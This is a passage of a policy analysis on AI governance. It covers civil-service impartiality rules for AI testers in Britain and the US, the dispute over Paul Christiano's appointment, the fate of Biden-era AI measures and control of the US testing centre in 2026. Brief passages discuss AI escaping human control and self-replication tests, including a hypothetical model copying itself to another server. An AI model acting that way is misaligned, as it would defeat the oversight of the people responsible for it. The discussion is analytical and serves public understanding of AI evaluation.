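Experts also disagree about whether AI is an emergency. By mid-March 2020 scientists were arguing over how fast COVID-19 was spreading and what to do about it, but hospitals were already treating patients. There are no comparable cases to settle whether a future AI system will escape human control. Bengio considers this a serious possibility. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt, and that drastic measures against speculative risks could do harm.

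*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. SAGE could usually state a central view and indicate the spread of opinion around it, but any central figure for the risk of extinction from AI would misrepresent the views of a large share of the field.

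American politicians are divided too. In September 2026 Trump dismissed leading scientists' warnings by saying "It's going to be fine", according to a Los Angeles Times article of that title (2026). An industry source told the newspaper that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the president's most worried advisers. About three weeks later Bessent called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report on technology's risks*. He may have changed his mind, or he may fear uncontrolled AI but dislike public alarm, as British ministers did during the BSE crisis.

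The *International AI Safety Report* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, while those that wait for proof may have no time left to prepare. The report suggests early-warning systems and rules that take effect when evidence of a particular danger appears, but it leaves governments to decide how much evidence to require.

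## Civil-service impartiality and officials with strong views on AI risk

Many officials who help governments decide how much evidence to require have firm views on AI risk. Some took a large pay cut to work in government because they fear a catastrophe, while others think such fears distract governments from current harms. British and American rules allow officials to hold either view but restrict how they can act on it.

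### The British rules

*The Civil Service code* (2015) sets out four values. Integrity means putting public duties above personal interests, and honesty means being truthful and open. Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence. Impartiality means judging each case on its merits and serving governments of any party equally well.

These values go back to the Northcote-Trevelyan Report of 1854, which recommended putting them into law, according to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*. Parliament did so in the 2010 Act, which obliges the government to publish a code requiring all four values from civil servants. Only another Act can remove them, but ministers can add rules without a vote in Parliament, according to the Institute for Government. In 2015 they added a rule that civil servants need ministerial authorisation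 for contact with the media.

Special advisers, the political appointees who assist ministers, must act with integrity and honesty but don't have to be objective or impartial. An expert who wants to argue for one AI policy from inside government therefore has more freedom as a special adviser than as a permanent civil servant, as long as the minister wants the same policy.

Ordinary civil servants must not ignore inconvenient facts or let their personal political views determine their advice. Once ministers have decided on a policy, officials must not frustrate it by declining to act.

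### The American rules

*Merit System Principles (5 USC § 2301)*, from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), lists nine principles that govern federal employment. Agencies should select and promote people solely on ability, knowledge and skills, after fair and open competition. They should treat staff without regard to political affiliation and protect them from coercion for partisan purposes. The MSPB explains that the rule on affiliation echoes the Pendleton Act of 1883, which replaced a system of political patronage.

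The Hatch Act limits political activity, which means activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a candidate or a partisan group. Most federal staff can campaign in their own time but not on duty or in a federal building, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *Federal Employee Hatch Act Information*. Career senior executives and staff of the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and some other bodies cannot take part in partisan campaigns at all. Special government employees must follow the act only while doing government business.

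The Hatch Act allows all federal employees to express opinions on issues. A tester at the US centre could sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI training without breaking the Act, unless the letter also backed a party or candidate and the tester signed it at work. Penalties for a violation include dismissal and a ban of up to five years from federal employment. Interpretations of the Act change. The watchdog group CREW reported in *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act* that the Office of Special Counsel had gone back to letting federal employees display campaign items at work if the items did not relate to a current candidate.

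The US centre's staff must also follow the Department of Commerce's department-wide order *Public Communications* (2008), which matters more to their daily work. The table compares it with the Hatch Act and the British code.

| Rules | Publish | Sign | Say |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Service Code | Official information only with authority, even after leaving | Nothing that breaks limits on political activity or would cost the official a future government's confidence | Media contact only with a minister's authorisation |
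| US Hatch Act | Opinions on issues; party material only off duty, with tighter limits for some staff | Open letters on AI policy; candidates' nominating petitions when off duty | Opinions on issues at any time; support for a candidate only off duty and away from federal buildings |
| Commerce Department order | Research results, after an approval that cannot depend on their policy implications | Personal letters about the department's work, after notice and a review of at most 14 days | Scientific conclusions from their own research; official statements on policy only by designated spokespeople |

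When a Commerce Department employee writes in a personal capacity, reviewers check only for restricted information, ethics violations and personal views that readers might mistake for the department's. A supervisor cannot block an article just because it criticises the department's AI policy. British civil servants do not have this freedom when dealing with the media.

### Scientific integrity since 2025

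Scientific-integrity policies govern how agencies carry out and report research. President Biden's *Memorandum on Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021) states that political considerations should never distort or influence scientific findings. In *Scientific Integrity* (2022), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, defined interference to include suppressing or altering findings.

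President Trump changed this approach in May 2025 with an executive order that sent agencies back to the policies of January 2021 while they wrote new ones, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Trump Signed Executive Order Directing Agencies to Revoke and Revise Agencies’ Scientific* (2025). The White House's order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires officials to state uncertainties, and agencies' new policies should provide for dissenting views. A senior political appointee in each agency oversees enforcement. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objected in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that the order contained no safeguards against political interference and let an appointee decide when findings needed correcting.

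The order also directs officials not to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios in agency decisions unless the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent. This could cause trouble for AI testers, because an appointee who considers an AI takeover science fiction would call it highly unlikely, while an official who puts the chance at 20% would not. Agency heads can exempt national-security work from the order, and that might include much of the US centre's testing.

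The Commerce Department's new policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), has an effective date of 19 August 2026. It prohibits fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but does not count honest error or differences of opinion as misconduct. Its definitions no longer mention the kind of interference that NOAA had described.

### Four meanings of "unbiased"

People who call an official biased may have any of four complaints in mind.

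- Neutrality between parties means working as hard for a government one voted against as for one's own side.
- Objectivity about evidence means reporting results accurately, including unwelcome ones.
- Absence of financial interest means having no shares, job offer or other private gain that depends on the decision.
- Absence of conviction means having no settled view on the subject.

British and American rules require officials to be neutral, objective and free from financial conflicts, but allow them to have convictions. British civil servants must serve the government "no matter what your own political beliefs are", which assumes that they have some. In the United States, the merit principles require agencies to hire solely on ability, knowledge and skills, which rules out testing candidates' beliefs about AI.

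Two evaluators with different convictions can both be objective. Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability in 90% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. Before the test, a worried evaluator puts the chance that a new model has the capability at 20%, and a sceptical one puts it at 1%. The test comes back positive, and each updates by Bayes' theorem:

worried evaluator: (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 69%

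sceptical evaluator: (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 8%

Neither has made a mistake. Both should report the positive result and the test's error rates, which don't depend on anyone's beliefs. If a minister asks how likely it is that the model is dangerous, they should explain that 69% and 8% depend heavily on how likely each of them thought it was before the test.

### Hard cases

Either country's rules allow an evaluator who thinks AI may cause human extinction to test models. She has to report reassuring results as fully as alarming ones. She can recommend a delay if her job includes giving advice, but the minister should be able to distinguish her recommendation from the test results.

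A colleague who thinks the extinction claim is baseless has the same duties. If ministers have decided to test whether models can escape human control, he must run the tests properly even if he thinks they waste money. If a model copies itself to another server, he cannot dismiss the result as a fluke without checking.

Impartiality is harder for an official who has to defend a policy she believes is dangerous, such as relying entirely on voluntary testing. In Britain she can argue against it privately before ministers decide. Afterwards she must help carry it out, and she can draft a speech that gives the ministers' reasons. But she cannot write that every frontier model has passed a government test if some developers refused access, because that would mislead the public. If her managers insist, she can complain under *The Civil Service Code* to the independent Civil Service Commission.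 The commission cannot help if she merely thinks the policy is foolish. If she still cannot carry out her instructions, she has to resign.

An American in the same position at the Commerce Department could publish an article opposing the policy in her own time, with a disclaimer and after the review. Federal law also protects her right to give information to Congress. These freedoms are much wider than a British official's, though they would be of limited help to someone on probation.

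Finally, a manager might ask a tester to leave out a finding. Some omissions are reasonable, such as removing instructions that would help an attacker. But if the manager deletes a failed safeguard test and keeps the conclusion that the safeguards are strong, the report misrepresents the research. In Britain, that would breach the duties of honesty and objectivity. Under the American policy, it could count as falsification.

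Withholding the whole report is different, because an unpublished report need not misrepresent anything. The Commerce order bars managers from rejecting research on policy grounds, but it does not protect communications that contain classified or proprietary information, which tests of unreleased models often involve. The White House could therefore tell the US centre to stop publishing, as it reportedly did in June 2026, without necessarily breaking the rules on falsification. A tester who reasonably believes the secrecy hides a substantial and specific danger to public safety can go to the agency's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, and the law forbids managers to retaliate.

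### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024, before the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment to the US centre, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the long-term future should be a priority) could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said the agency had rushed him through hiring, and the choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

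VentureBeat attributed the story to "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge, but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. When the department announced the appointment in April, Ars Technica looked for public signs that NIST staff were considering resigning and found none, according to a copy of its report on NewsBlur. The department does not comment on staffing. The lack of public statements is weak evidence against the story, because unhappy employees rarely announce it. Some staff probably did object, but nobody has shown that anyone resigned.

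The news coverage also simplified Christiano's views. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted his remark about a 50/50 chance of "doom", and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported this as a 50/50 chance of AI "wiping out humanity". Christiano's own estimates, reported by Ars Technica, were a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that period at 46%, but this could happen without extinction. He described the numbers as guesses and advised people not to defer to them. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of effective altruism, accused him of making up random numbers.

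The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* cited his doctorate in computer science and his work on chatbot training and model testing. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" to handle the chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's executive order had assigned to NIST. But Kaushik understood the scientists' apprehension and said it would be a shame to lose NIST's best people.

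Critics objected mainly to Christiano's convictions and inferred that he would lack objectivity. His record gives some evidence against this. In 2023 his non-profit helped test GPT-4 and concluded that the model was ineffective at copying itself without human help. So people who feared an AI takeover published a reassuring result. He also said at the time that the risk was low enough to justify continued AI development, if companies had good plans to detect and respond to greater danger. This doesn't settle whether the hiring process was fair. If Raimondo did choose him personally for a non-political job, staff could reasonably ask how open the competition had been, whatever he believed.

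### Effective altruism in government

The wider argument is whether a small movement has gained too much influence over AI policy. Critics point to the donor-funded fellows in Congress and to NIST's plans to give research grants connected with the US centre. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised NIST for lacking transparency and not announcing a competition for those grants. According to VentureBeat, one potential recipient was RAND, which had ties to effective altruism and the AI industry.

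Some critics object to the movement's priorities. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that people should worry about what humans do with technology, "not what technology autonomously does". Others suspect commercial motives. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win rules favouring established companies, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. (The article's author discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic.)

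Defenders reply that elected leaders set the agenda. Kaushik pointed out that Biden's order had given NIST its tasks, and Bender agreed that the order was "the underlying problem" behind Christiano's appointment, though she thought NIST could have taken a different direction. Defenders can also point out that concern about powerful AI is no longer confined to one movement. In 2026, Trump's officials restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay a release. But those decisions were about cyberattacks, so they do little to support predictions of extinction.

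The evidence shows that people connected with effective altruism gained access to government and often agreed with one another, but not that any official followed a donor's instructions to change a test result or a clause. The complaint about NIST's grants seems the strongest, because an agency should explain how it awards public money regardless of who receives it.

### Neutral competence and its limits

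In political science, "neutral competence", a term associated with Herbert Kaufman's work in the 1950s, is the ideal that officials apply their expertise by objective standards instead of personal or party loyalties. If testers meet that ideal, a new government can keep them, and a minister who distrusts effective altruists can still use their measurements. Kaushik made a similar case for NIST, whose reputation depends on methodical measurement. He wanted the centre to build on that strength instead of trying to change NIST's mission.

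The opposing argument is that nobody can be an expert on a contested risk without holding views about it. No established method exists for measuring the chance that AI will escape human control, so testers must first decide what is worth measuring. Bender's priorities would lead them to study how employers or police forces use AI, while Christiano's lead them to test what models can do by themselves. Christiano has also written that underestimating models' capabilities is a much larger risk than causing an accident during a test. Testers need to make some judgement about which of these mistakes is worse to decide how hard to push a model.

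Both arguments are persuasive, but they apply to different decisions. Governments can insist on neutral competence in how officials run tests and report results. Using it as a hiring standard would exclude many of the people who developed the tests, since they often did so because they were worried about AI risk.

### Remedies

Disclosure works well for financial conflicts because an official can sell the shares that cause them, but officials can't get rid of their beliefs in the same way. Disclosing past public statements may help readers interpret an official's recommendation. However, requiring staff to declare their views on extinction risk from AI would create a belief test that a hostile appointee could use to remove people.

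Publishing methods does more to limit bias, because outsiders can check a test without knowing what the tester believes. For example, the number of attempts can change the result. A model that succeeds at an attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, but a 92% chance in 50. A worried tester might continue until the attack works, and a sceptical one might stop after ten failures. If they fix the number in advance and publish the success rate, neither can steer the result this way. Some details would help attackers or reveal company secrets, but testers could share those privately with a partner institute before starting.

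Testing teams that include both people worried about AI risk and sceptics can catch problems earlier. A worried evaluator and a sceptical one could agree before a test on what result would change each of their minds. Such teams are hard to recruit because there are few experienced testers. A single sceptic on a team of ten may also make the team look balanced without having much influence.

A tester who disagrees with a report's conclusion could easily record that dissent by attaching a signed page that explains why. This practice would have preserved the minority views that SAGE's minutes left out. Trump's 2025 order asks agencies to provide for dissenting views, so American testers could cite it in support. But testers will be reluctant to sign if the person who reads the dissent can also end their career, so a career scientist outside the reporting line should receive a copy.

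## What was reversed in the United States in 2025, and what survived

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's AI order within hours of taking office in January 2025. Most of the other measures in the table lasted longer, and two still exist in altered form or under threat of revision.

| Measure | Instrument | Date | Fate | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | October 2023 | Ended | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
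| Compute reporting rule | Proposed Commerce Department regulation | September 2024 | Never took effect | Trump revoked the order behind it before the department finished the rule |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Two budget office memoranda | March and September 2024 | Replaced, with much of the content kept | The budget office issued new memoranda in April 2025 |
| National security memorandum (NSM-25) | Presidential memorandum | October 2024 | Outlived the order, then replaced | Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 |
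| AI diffusion rule | Export regulation | January 2025 | Never enforced, then replaced | The Commerce Department stopped enforcement in May 2025 and repealed the rule in November 2026 |
| The US centre and its access agreements | Unit inside NIST; voluntary agreements | November 2023; August 2024 | Survived with a new name and mission | Still running; the centre later renegotiated the agreements |
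| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | January 2023 | Survived | Still available when the 2025 AI Action Plan called for changes |

### Two orders in three days

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including his order on AI. Trump gave no reason specific to AI. He told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review everything the government had done under the revoked orders, and gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

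Trump set out his own AI policy three days later. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His science adviser, his national security adviser and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency had to review all the actions that agencies had taken under Biden's AI order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If they couldn't do so immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules permitted in the meantime.

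The order also gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Senior officials had 180 days to give Trump an action plan.

OMB issued its replacements on 3 April, ten days late. Biden's version required agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, and to monitor them afterwards. Trump's version put both kinds of system in a single "high-impact" category. It kept the tests, the impact assessments and the chief AI officers, but dropped much of the language on equity and discrimination. The administration evidently found this version workable, because the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) used it as a reference point for rules on military and intelligence systems.

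Trump launched the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 and signed three executive orders the same day. One of them revoked Biden's order on building AI data centres, according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Biden had signed that order six days before leaving office.

### Why revoking an order leaves its results in place

Agencies usually carry out an executive order with powers that Congress has given them. Revoking the order ends the instruction and any unmet deadlines, but published guidance stays published and officials keep their jobs unless someone takes a further step. A regulation stays in force until the agency repeals it, which normally means writing another regulation and giving reasons.

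Biden's order had required officials to prepare a national security memorandum on AI, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes, but Biden issued it as a separate presidential instruction. The memorandum survived the 45-day review and a second batch of rescissions in March 2025, and Trump did not replace it until more than 16 months after revoking the order.

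The compute reporting duty had no such protection, because the Commerce Department had only proposed its permanent rule.

The diffusion rule took the longest to remove. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January 2025 to control where advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models could go. Close allies would have had easy access to chips, most other countries would have faced limits, and China would have remained largely shut out. It was based on a 2018 export control law, so revoking the AI order did not affect the rule.

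The Biden-era AI diffusion rule required companies to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, the Department of Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule in a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), and told its staff not to enforce it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department had rescinded the rule, but the department had not begun the legal steps to repeal it.

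Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded a year later that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. It also found that a blanket promise not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. The department had replied that the press release was only a first step and had no final legal effect.

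A company that exported chips without a required licence was breaking a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their deals against the rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

The department sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The repeal took effect on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the press release, as part of a new chip rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

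The new rule is tougher than the old one in some respects. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese and certain other companies more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this limit notably low, since the diffusion rule let companies export more than twice as much in a small order without a licence. However, the new rule drops the worldwide licensing requirement and the controls on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

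### What happened to the US centre's staff

Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, left in early February 2025. The Paris AI summit opened a few days later, and the American delegation reportedly included none of the centre's staff. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. Three months earlier, the centre had hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

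The remaining staff could easily have lost their jobs. On Trump's first day, the Office of Personnel Management suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees on probation. According to Hyperdimensional, that included nearly everyone at the centre because it was so new. The office later added a paragraph saying it was not directing agencies to dismiss anyone, and the mass dismissal did not happen. But for several weeks, the risk of dismissal gave testers with offers from AI companies a very good reason to leave.

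In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its mission shifted towards standards, national security and competitiveness, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. Lutnick presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation, but the centre continued to test American models and took on more work assessing foreign ones.

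### How Dean Ball wrote the Action Plan

Dean Ball, who had defended the US centre in his March 2025 essay, joined OSTP that spring and became the main drafter of the Action Plan. He described the work in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview published soon after he left in August. By his estimate, OSTP had 25 or 30 staff, compared with about 150 under Biden. It had no control over agency budgets.

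Ball had influence because he controlled the draft and decided what it would say when two agencies asked for incompatible changes, much as the chairs of the EU Code did. He had done most of the research before joining the government, and by late April he had a draft that was about three-quarters the same as the published version. Some of the more than 10,000 public comments helped him, particularly on electricity for data centres.

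Ball spent the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree to the plan. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it and, for context, the others under the same objective, so that 20 to 40 small negotiations could run in parallel. He also used AI to predict agencies' objections. White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before publication, but agencies saw it only at the end. Withholding the full plan from agencies reduced the risk of leaks and kept officials from rewriting sections outside their area, but it also gave experts in one agency little chance to catch a mistake in another's section.

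The finished plan contained more than 90 recommendations and kept a surprising amount of earlier work. The US centre was to continue evaluating frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. NIST and the centre were to publish guidance to help agencies run their own evaluations, similar to what Ball had proposed in March. The plan also called for screening synthetic DNA orders to guard against biological weapons, a precaution Biden's executive order had promoted.

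Other work survived in a different form. Ball had complained in Hyperdimensional that NIST, unlike the centre, was preoccupied with bias, misinformation and environmental sustainability, and cited the risk framework as an example. The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, but did not call for withdrawing the document. Biden's data-centre order had concentrated on federal land. Ball thought land was not the main obstacle, so the new policy emphasised it less but still let agencies offer sites. In September 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for AI data centres at its Idaho laboratory.

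The plan's recommendations were worded as things agencies "should" do, so agencies did not have to follow them. Ball visited agencies to win over their leaders, and the president, vice president and five cabinet secretaries appeared at the launch. In his last weeks in the job, agencies began asking for OSTP's view more often, and some cited the plan to justify related work that it did not include.

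Ball could do this partly because he accepted the administration's aims. White House recruiters asked candidates to predict what the president would think about subjects he had probably never discussed, such as legal liability for AI, and to defend their predictions. An adviser who wanted to keep the testing programme had to present it as part of American dominance in AI. Ball had already made a version of that argument in public.

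His account is still not independent, because he wrote the document he is describing. National security staff and AI companies also wanted testing to continue, and the Commerce Department had renamed the centre and kept it running before the plan appeared. The similarities between his March essay and the plan suggest that he shaped the recommendations on evaluation, but they do not show that he saved the centre. He left after about four months, having concluded that the next stage needed people who knew how the agencies worked and that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas.

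### The administration's case for the reversal

Trump's officials argued that Biden's policies held back American companies and built political views into technology. Executive Order 14179 called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Commerce Department said the diffusion rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov. Trump had also promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, which gave him some mandate to do so.

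Ball made the argument more carefully, saying that Biden's officials had stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to human extinction. He thought this made the policy almost impossible to carry out and also partisan, so conservatives who disliked one part came to distrust all of it. He pointed out that most of the people worried about catastrophes were not working on bias.

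This criticism of the order's breadth is fair. With more than 100 tasks, the order gave almost any opponent something to dislike. The claim about innovation is weaker, at least for frontier models, because the order only required their developers to report. The diffusion rule is a better example of a burden, since it would have required licences for many ordinary sales. But Ball objected mainly to the rule's complexity and to country classifications that caused offence, and he supported a simpler worldwide licensing rule.

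The White House made its case against the national security memorandum later. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it blamed the memorandum for "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single suppliers. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, gave separate assessments of the replacement in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz found "more continuity than change" on the policies that affect national security agencies. Nguyen saw a larger shift in testing, from voluntary work through NIST to the security agencies' own facilities and contracts. The privacy group EPIC was more hostile, and titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

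### Why some measures lasted

The usual explanation for what survived is its connection to national security. Before Trump took office, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) noted that administrations have traditionally kept much of their predecessors' security policy, and that parts of Biden's memorandum fitted Trump's first-term approach. Testing AI models for cyberattack and biological weapons risks was also easier to defend to the new officials than work on discrimination.

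But the diffusion rule was a national security measure too, and the department abandoned it before companies had to comply. Industry support probably explains the difference. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, had campaigned against the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a letter in October 2024 asking Congress to make the US centre permanent. The centre gave them expert testing and had no power to block their products.

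The centre was also cheap and would have been hard to replace, as Ball had argued. The new officials soon gave it work. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that they lagged behind American models and were less secure. These findings suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

Some measures may have lasted because senior officials weren't paying attention to them. NIST had published its risk framework nine months before Biden's order, so a review of actions taken under the order might not have covered it. FedScoop reported that the future of a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers computing power was unclear after Trump's January orders. The foundation said it was reviewing the orders, and the pilot continued and was later endorsed by the Action Plan. The agency AI rules had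 firmer support, because Congress had separately required OMB to issue guidance on the subject.

### How much was lost

The revocation of Biden's order came too late to undo much of what it had achieved, because agencies had already written their reports, appointed AI officers and listed their uses of AI. According to MeriTalk, they reported more than 1,700 uses by the end of 2024, up from 757 a year earlier, although the order was surely not the only reason for the increase.

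The reporting duty was probably the most important loss for frontier safety. Without it, the government depended on what companies chose to share about their largest training runs. The loss is hard to measure because the permanent reporting system had never operated, and the department might have asked weak questions or failed to check the answers.

The diffusion rule might have had larger effects. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that dropping enforcement weakened controls on sales to Chinese firms. It infers from guidance the department issued in May 2026 that American companies had sold advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China. The diffusion rule would have required licences for many such sales, but nobody knows how well the department would have enforced it. The same buyers might still have got some of the chips through smugglers or used them in rented data centres.

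People who cared about discrimination and civil rights lost more than people who cared about catastrophic misuse. The new OMB memoranda covered equity much less, and the Action Plan directed NIST to remove several topics that the first group cared about from its framework. The testers kept their access agreements and most of their programme. By June 2026 the administration had taken a more cautious approach to frontier models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), and it had a working test centre available.

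## Control of the US testing centre in 2026

The Trump administration kept the testing centre it inherited, but in 2026 it changed who ran the centre, what the centre could publish and whom its staff answered to. None of these changes required a new law. During the same months, the White House became far more interested in what frontier models could do.

The centre's new name is poor evidence about its standing, because the centre was one of many offices that had to change their wording. Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in their reports, websites and official letters, according to RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

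### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. The Washington Post reported that the administration removed him after four days. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk.

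The Commerce Department gave a different account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The two accounts agree that the department chose Burns and reversed the decision within days, but they differ on whether he ever held the job. The official gave no reason. The dispute with Anthropic is a plausible one, although the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using an Anthropic model at the time. Critics of Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024 had objected mainly to his beliefs, whereas the reported objection to Burns concerned a former employer. Any researcher at a frontier company who is considering the same move now has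 to consider the risk of losing the new job in the first week.

Fall was a safer choice politically because he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote a letter citing reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether Fall left by choice.

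The department said in July that it might name a permanent director within weeks. In November the head of NIST was still the centre's acting director, according to ABC News. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to argue with the White House about a report, and less reason to think it worthwhile.

### The NSA takes the lead on classified tests

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

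Under the order, these agencies are to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the order does not mention the centre. It also calls for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, but that clause does not mention Commerce.

The NSA has advantages for this work, including knowledge of what foreign attackers can already do, but its secrecy also has drawbacks. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the threshold. Foreign companies may also hesitate to hand their models to an American signals intelligence agency.

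In principle, the order left the centre plenty of work. The classified measurements cover only cyber capabilities, not biological or chemical weapons, and NIST still says the centre will "lead unclassified evaluations" of all three risks. But some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

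### What the centre still published

The same story, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The centre was expected to continue its tests and share the results inside government.

The centre published several documents after the reported instruction, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

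| Date in 2026 | Document | Publisher | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July (date on the report) | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | The US centre | Tests of a Chinese model that was already public |
| By 13 August | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 | The US centre and UK AISI | Cyber tests of a Chinese model that was already public |
| October | Practices for AI incidents | The US centre, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary guidance, with no test results |
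| 28 October | DualChem, a chemistry test | Scale AI, a company working with the centre | The company's results for about 30 frontier models |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | NIST | Methods, for public comment |

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the most capable model whose weights anyone could download at the time. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber tests it performed similarly to an Anthropic model released four months before GLM-5.2.

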